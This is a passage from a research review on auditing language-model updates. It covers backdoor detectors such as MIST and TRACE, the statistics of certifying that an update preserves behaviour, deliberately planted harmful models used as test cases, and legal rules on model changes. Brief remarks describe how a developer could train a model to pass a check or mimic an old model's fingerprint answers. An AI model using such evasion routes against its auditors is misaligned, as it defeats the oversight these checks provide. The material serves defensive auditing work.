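3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these distances over the 15 pairs.
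4. Measure the same distances $d$ for the real update, and flag it if $(d - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (d - \mu)$ exceeds a limit that 99.9% of harmless updates should stay below.

The histograms are the "spectra" of the title. The last formula measures how unusual the update is, given how much harmless updates normally vary. Across four image datasets and eight kinds of backdoor, MIST flagged 286 of 320 backdoored models and none of 40 clean ones.

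The researchers then added one more round of harmless fine-tuning before the test. MIST now flagged 297 of the 320 backdoored models, but also 6 of the 40 clean ones, a false positive rate of 15% where the limit was meant to allow 0.1%. The models had moved further from their starting point, so the measured range of harmless change no longer fitted them. Pasini and colleagues recommend measuring that range again when clean data becomes available.

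Pre-training a large language model 15 times for this purpose would be too expensive. An auditor could instead make 15 harmless fine-tunes of version 1 and measure how much each one changes the model, but this variant is untested here.

### Cost, sensitivity and false alarms

The table puts the published figures next to those for the transfer check. "Not reported" means that the studies discussed here give no figure.

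| Method | Extra work | Harmful changes caught | False alarms on harmless updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | Score about 2 million tokens | Not reported | Not reported |
| Frozen probe | Score a set of labelled prompts | Not reported | AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of Duan's LoRA tests |
| Average activation difference | Run 10,000 short texts and an agent | Broad objective named for 91% of 33 narrow fine-tunes | Not reported for the agent; little or no trace in three chat-tuned models |
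| SAE on differences | Train a new SAE for each update | 25% of trigger samples, the most possible, for one backdoor | Not reported |
| Strongest weight directions | Decompose the weights and monitor traffic | 67% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts | Not reported for updates; under 1% of ordinary prompts |
| TRACE | 12 to 24 short fine-tunes per original model | AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 for harmful compliance, 0.23 for backdoors | No rate at a fixed threshold |
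| MIST | 15 rounds of training and fine-tuning | 286 of 320 backdoored image classifiers | 0 of 40, then 6 of 40 after another harmless update |

The transfer check saves little compute over the average activation difference. Both require running the two versions on the same text, and the activation differences came from only 50,000 tokens. The transfer check does take clearly less compute than training new SAEs or a set of reference models.

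The detection rates aren't comparable, because each study used different models and a different kind of harm. The false-alarm column has the most gaps. The 43% for frozen probes comes from adapters with harmless purposes. The probes had become less accurate, so the warnings were correct about the probes, but they would be false alarms if the auditor took them as signs of a harmful update.

Bao and colleagues come closest to a head-to-head test. They also ran CANARY, which uses probes to compare the two models' representations. Its AUC was 0.66 to 0.73 in the tests where TRACE scored 0.91 to 1.00. A version of the method from *Watch the Weights* scored 0.57 to 0.66, but Zhong and Raghunathan designed the original to flag prompts, so the comparison is hardly fair. CANARY isn't quite a transfer check, so a proper test would run a frozen SAE and a frozen probe on the same updates as these methods,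 including the harmless controls. The models from these studies would be a good place to start because the researchers already know which ones they trained to be harmful.

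## What must a check show before a pass counts as certification?

A certificate is a claim with a known risk of being wrong. To certify an update, an auditor has to state what property she vouches for, on which population of inputs, within what tolerance, and how likely her procedure is to certify an update that doesn't qualify. Let $q$ be the true rate at which the new model violates the property on that population, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance and $\alpha$ the risk she accepts. Her procedure must then satisfy

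$$P(\text{certify}) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever} \quad q > \varepsilon$$

The transfer check supplies only some of this:

| Part | What a certificate might state | What the transfer check supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The probe gives both versions the same verdict | A score, which could stand for any of several meanings of "preserved" |
| Population | Prompts that users send to version 2 | Whatever text the tester had |
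| Tolerance | The verdict changes on at most 1% of prompts | A limit on the fall in the score |
| Risk of wrongly certifying | At most 5% | Nothing |

Of the things certification requires, the check has only a tolerance, and that tolerance still needs justification. For example, nobody has shown that a drop of 0.04 in a probe's AUC is harmless.

### No significant drop is weaker than equivalence

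Suppose a probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the standard error of the fall is 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the true fall then runs from about −0.01 to 0.07. The interval includes zero, so the auditor can report no significant drop. But it also includes falls larger than her tolerance of 0.05, so she hasn't shown that the probe still works well enough.

A "no significant drop" criterion is also easier to pass with a weaker test. Fewer prompts widen the confidence interval and make it more likely to include zero. An auditor with ten prompts would almost never find a significant drop.

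An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is too large, and the auditor has to produce enough data to reject that. If she cares only about a fall, the upper 95% limit on the fall must be below the tolerance. Here that limit is

$$0.03 + 1.645 \times 0.02 = 0.063$$

so the update doesn't qualify. She would need about 2.7 times as many prompts to certify it, assuming that the measured fall stayed at 0.03. If a rise would also count as a failure to preserve the property, she runs a second test in the other direction. Statisticians call the pair TOST, for two one-sided tests.

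The transfer check compares the measured fall with the tolerance of 0.05 and ignores sampling error, so an update with a true fall of exactly 0.05 passes about half the time. If the standard error is 0.02, an update with a true fall of 0.06 still passes 31% of the time, and the chance of a wrong pass drops below 5% only when the true fall exceeds about 0.083.

An equivalence test is only as strict as its margin. *Where Did the Update Go?* uses one such test, TOST, to show that a modified training method preserves the intended effect of some updates. The margin is half the original effect, so a method could lose nearly half of the effect and still pass.

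### What zero failures can rule out

Now suppose the auditor runs 2,000 randomly sampled prompts through both versions and finds no prompt on which the probe's verdict changed. If the true rate of change were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{2000}$. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5%:

$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{2000} = 0.15\%$$

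A perfect result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%, which would be 1,500 failures a day for a service that handles a million prompts a day. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample, so an audit of web text covers only web text. *Where Did the Update Go?* gives a rule for moderate mismatches. If no kind of input is more than $w$ times as common in real use as in the audit, the failure rate in real use is at most $w$ times the audited rate. With $w = 10$, the limit of 0.15% becomes 1.5%. The rule gives no limit for inputs that never occur in the audited population. Rare inputs within that population are nearly as hard to deal with. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger, a random sample of 2,000 has only a 2% chance of including one.

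The inputs must also be independent. Gemma Scope computed its reconstruction scores on two million tokens from 2,048 passages. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and an author, so this sample is much closer to 2,048 independent observations than to two million.

An auditor can also invalidate the calculation by checking results as they arrive and stopping when they look good. *Where Did the Update Go?* simulated an auditor who recalculated an ordinary 95% upper limit after every five samples and wrongly certified 33% of updates whose failure rate was at the 2% tolerance. A test designed for continuous monitoring wrongly certified 3.3%. If the update has no failures, this test needs only 172 samples to certify the 2% limit, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149.

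### How much should a pass reassure her?

An auditor can seldom test the property she cares about. She can show that a probe's AUC fell by less than 0.05, but she wants to know whether the update is harmful. How much she can infer about harm from a pass depends on how often harmful updates pass.

Here is an illustration with partly invented numbers. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that ordinary updates pass 57% of the time, because 43% of Duan's LoRA tests had a large drop. If harmful updates pass at a rate $h$, the risk that remains after a pass is

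$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1\,h}{0.1\,h + 0.9 \times 0.57}$$

| Share of harmful updates that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 13.5% |
| 57% | 10% |
| 30% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 1.0% |

If harmful updates pass as often as ordinary ones, the risk that an update is harmful stays at 10% after a pass. If only 30% of harmful updates pass, the risk falls to about 5.5%, which is useful but not enough for certification. A pass could even raise the risk if small malicious edits disturb the activations less than large harmless ones, because harmful updates would then pass more often than ordinary ones.

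The 57% is a rough estimate because Duan's figure counts individual probe tests, whereas the auditor needs a pass rate for whole updates. That rate would be lower if she required every probe to pass. Even with a better figure for ordinary updates, she would still lack the most important number, $h$, which no study covered here has measured for a transfer check.

### Planting harmful changes on purpose

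The auditor can estimate $h$ by running the check on models that someone has deliberately made harmful, with ordinary updates as controls. A reasonable design has five steps:

1. List the kinds of harm that a pass should make less likely, such as complying with dangerous requests, giving bad medical advice, or misbehaving when a trigger appears.
2. For each harmful model, train a harmless twin from the same starting point, with equally long training on data in the same format.
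3. Test the behaviour of both. If the planted harm didn't take hold, the model doesn't belong in the harmful group.
4. Fix the artifact, the test text and the tolerance, and have someone score the models without knowing which are harmful.
5. Report the pass rate of each group, with confidence intervals, for each kind of harm.

The twins show whether the check is reacting to the harm or only to extra training. A second control compares version 1 with itself under different computing conditions. Grouping prompts into different batches slightly changes the rounding inside a model, and the check can't detect changes smaller than whatever difference this produces.

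The sample size is the number of trained models, because twenty probes tested on one backdoored model give twenty scores but only one example of a harmful update. Suppose 6 of 20 harmful models pass, which gives the 30% in the table. The 95% interval for $h$ runs from about 12% to 54%, so in the example the risk after a pass could be from 2.3% to 9.6%. If none of the 20 passes, $h$ could still be as high as 14%. About 60 harmful models would all have to be rejected to bring the upper limit on $h$ below 5% and the risk after a pass below 1%.

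Sixty short fine-tunes are feasible for a small model, and the auditor can reuse them to check every later update. Pooling different kinds of harm would be a mistake, however, because a good average can hide a failure on one kind, such as the failure of Bao and colleagues' method on backdoors.

The bigger limitation is that testers can plant only the harms they think of. A developer who knows the check can train a model to pass it, so at least one group of test models should come from people trying to do that. Even then, the result is a pass rate for known kinds of attack. The one-in-ten starting risk must come from other evidence, such as who made the update and what data they used.

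### A certificate with all four parts

*Where Did the Update Go?*, by Muhammad Usama and Muhammad Saad Qadir, shows what a proper certificate for a model update looks like. It starts from the observation that a useful update should change some of the model's decisions, so a limit on the total amount of change would reject it. Instead, the developer declares in advance where the changes will occur. She describes a region of inputs $E$, the declared change envelope, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the description before training, so that she can't redraw the region later. Any decision that changes outside the region counts as leakage:

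$$\lambda(E) = P\big(d_{new}(x) \ne d_{old}(x) \,\big|\, x \notin E\big)$$

Here $d_{old}(x)$ and $d_{new}(x)$ are the old and new versions' decisions on input $x$. The property is that decisions stay the same, the population is the traffic outside $E$, and the developer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a risk $\alpha$. The test needs no labels because it only compares the two versions' decisions.

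Most of the experiments used about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. Usama and Qadir gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B narrow LoRA updates, such as training on medical questions, training on legal questions, and a new office policy that files science and technology news under business. These are the results for Qwen:

| Update | Share of questions in declared scope | In-scope decisions changed | Out-of-scope decisions changed | Share of all changes that were in scope |
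|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| News policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |

Across the domain and policy updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared scope. Rerunning the old Qwen with different batches changed only 0.7% of its decisions, so random noise explains few of these changes.

Much of the leakage would not have shown up in accuracy scores. After the medical update, 7.7% of Qwen's answers on other subjects switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

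The policy update leaked because the model partly learned to prefer the letter C. In the news questions, "science and technology" was always option D and "business" was always option C, and 82% to 84% of the model's out-of-scope changes were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, which is still too high to certify at 5%.

### Earning the certificate

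None of the plain LoRA updates could certify leakage of 5% or less. Usama and Qadir made them certifiable by adding a term to the training loss that anchors the new model to the old one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \text{KL}\big(p_{old}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{new}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the difference. The average covers unlabelled prompts in the same format as the real traffic. This works because, as a short proof shows, the decision can change only where the KL divergence is at least $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap between the probabilities the old model gives its top two options. For example, if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the decision cannot change while the divergence on that question stays below 0.045.

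With $\beta = 1$, anchoring cut Qwen's leakage to 3.3% for the medical update, 2.2% for the legal one and 1.6% for the news policy. With a suitable $\beta$ for each, all six medical, legal and policy updates on the two models received a certificate of at most 5% leakage, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled out-of-scope questions. After retraining with new random seeds, all six passed again on a reserved set of questions, though one needed a different $\beta$. Anchoring fully preserved the intended policy change, but Qwen lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

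Anchoring trains the model on something close to what the audit measures. That would weaken a pass if the audit measured a proxy, such as a probe's score. Here the audit directly measures the certified property, unchanged decisions, on questions not used in training. However, the certificate covers little else. When the anchored medical and policy models answered short factual questions in their own words, the substance of 10% to 26% of the answers changed, compared with about 5% when the old models were rerun.

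The method fails on open-ended chat. Rerunning the unchanged model with different batches altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another language model. A tiny numerical difference can change one word early in a long reply, which then affects everything after it. Neither the updates nor the unchanged models could be certified to a limit of 5%, or even 10%, on such changes. The certificate therefore cannot cover most of what a chat assistant does.

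An average can also hide damage in one area. An anchored update that taught Qwen false facts changed only 5.3% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions, but about 90% of its answers to related questions about other people and things. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each area that matters.

Small changes also add up over a series of updates. If each version leaks up to 5% relative to the one before, the limits add up to 100% after 20 updates and guarantee nothing. The transfer check has the same problem if the auditor resets the baseline after every pass. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probe's AUC could fall from 0.99 to almost 0.79 over four updates that each pass. She should compare every new version with the one she originally audited.

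The certificate covers behaviour, not internals, and two models could agree on 95% of decisions for entirely different reasons. Usama and Qadir also warn against reading "certified" as "safe", because the certificate doesn't restrict what the model does inside the declared region. A developer who declared every possible input would have zero leakage, so anyone who relies on the certificate needs to know how much traffic the region covers.

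The same statistics could work for an artifact. The method only needs a decision that the auditor can compute without labels, such as whether a frozen probe's score exceeds a fixed threshold. The auditor would count a prompt as changed if the probe flagged it in one version but not in the other, and would certify that this happens on at most 1% of real traffic. This test would have all four parts, and it would detect many of the shifts in score level that AUC doesn't detect. But it would certify only the probe's classifications, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

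### Certifying a region of weights in advance

A different approach certifies updates in advance. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weight settings around the current model in which every model meets a requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. In the simplest version, the region is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. A developer can then train by any method, on any data, and move the result to the nearest point in the box. The guarantee holds even if she had bad intentions, because it covers the worst model in the box.

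The method finds that worst case by pushing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an input of 2 passes through a weight that may lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and after a second such weight it lies between 1.62 and 2.42. After 32 such weights, the output could be anywhere from 0.07 to 42, which guarantees almost nothing. Real networks are more complicated, but they have the same problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds loosen with depth and width, and that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen.

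The proof rests on several assumptions. The test examples must be independent draws from the population of interest, and training must not have used them. The measure must have fixed limits, as accuracy does and prediction loss doesn't. With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling margin for accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 2000}} \approx 2.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the worst model in the box would have to score at least 92.7% on the sample to support a guarantee of 90%. The standard version of the method also needs activation functions that never decrease as their input grows. Llama and Gemma use functions that dip slightly before they rise, so they would need one of the extensions that the paper mentions.

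The language experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the box covers only a single linear layer. The researchers trained that layer to detect hate speech or classify sentiment from the frozen text representations of existing language models. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task after an update to new data, but the activations below the classifier stayed the same only because that part of the model was frozen.

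The requirement could in principle concern an artifact, since the framework accepts any suitable measure. For example, an auditor could ask for a box within which a frozen probe stays at least 90% accurate. Nobody seems to have computed such a box for the middle layers of a large language model, and the widening ranges suggest that it would be very small.

### When does an audit expire?

Most audits come with no comparable guarantees, so people who rely on them must decide for how long. Brundage and colleagues argue that every finding should state the conditions under which it holds, and that auditors should treat it as "automatically deprecated" once a key assumption fails. They propose periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture; reviews after major events, such as a new release; and continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly.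 A transfer check could serve as one of the automated monitors. A false alarm would then lead to an unneeded review, and the other reviews would still take place if the check missed a change.

A fixed expiry date is a poor substitute for this. In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether such evidence lasts that long by asking commercial language models whether to invest in startups with identical pitches, whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. By September 2026, providers had retired two of four models he had audited a year earlier and withdrawn a third from the service he used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size, so the old audit now overstated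 the bias. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but failed to give the promised notice in both cases Facchini could check.

An audit can't lapse when the model changes unless someone can detect the change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "bound" if later users can establish which system it was about. This is routine for software, because a cryptographic hash of a file changes whenever the file does. A hosted AI system is harder to identify, because the provider may change the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters or hardware without changing the model's name. OpenAI attaches a fingerprint to its responses for this purpose. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded it 69,600 times over two months for six model names, and concluded that none of the names, including those with a fixed date,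 referred to a stable enough system.

One proposed remedy is for the provider's hardware to issue cryptographic proof of which configuration is running. Another is for outsiders to identify the system from its answers to a set of test questions. This needs no cooperation from the provider, but a provider who knows the questions could tune a new model to answer them like the old one.

An auditor of internals has the weight files, so she can record a hash of the exact version she examined. She should also record the system prompt and chat format, because these change the activations even if the weights stay the same. She can use the hash to confirm that the updated model differs from the one she audited, but not to judge whether the difference matters, because even a small edit changes the hash completely.

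### Changes declared in advance

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the system continues to learn after release, changes to it don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the assessment must have covered the planned changes.

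That wording may be out of date. The Commission's edition carries a warning that a later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended Article 43 and that the text shown doesn't yet include the amendments. The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. The Omnibus moves compliance to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank issue paper whose supporters included Apple and Microsoft.

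The exception may not cover a developer's fine-tune that ships as version 2, because Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically. CERRE treats replacing an underlying language model with a newer one as an unclear case that depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. A general-purpose chat model outside the high-risk categories has no initial conformity assessment to compare the new version with.

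In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), concerns plans that a manufacturer submits before making changes. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covers an earlier version of the guidance, explains that a plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. Some modifications still require a new application.

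Both arrangements resemble a declared change envelope, but neither Article 43 nor Recital 128 says how a provider should prove that an update stayed within its plan, and neither sets a tolerance or an acceptable risk of error. Usama and Qadir knew of no method that produced this evidence for language models, and their own method works only where the output is a clear decision. Like the envelope, the law is also vulnerable to broad declarations. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how widely to define the first assessment, because a wider assessment means fewer later changes need a new one.

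A change that stays within its approved plan can also cause problems elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was validated on the old scores, so it may now miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has modified it. A frozen probe depends on a language model in the same way, so an approved update to the model can make the probe unreliable.
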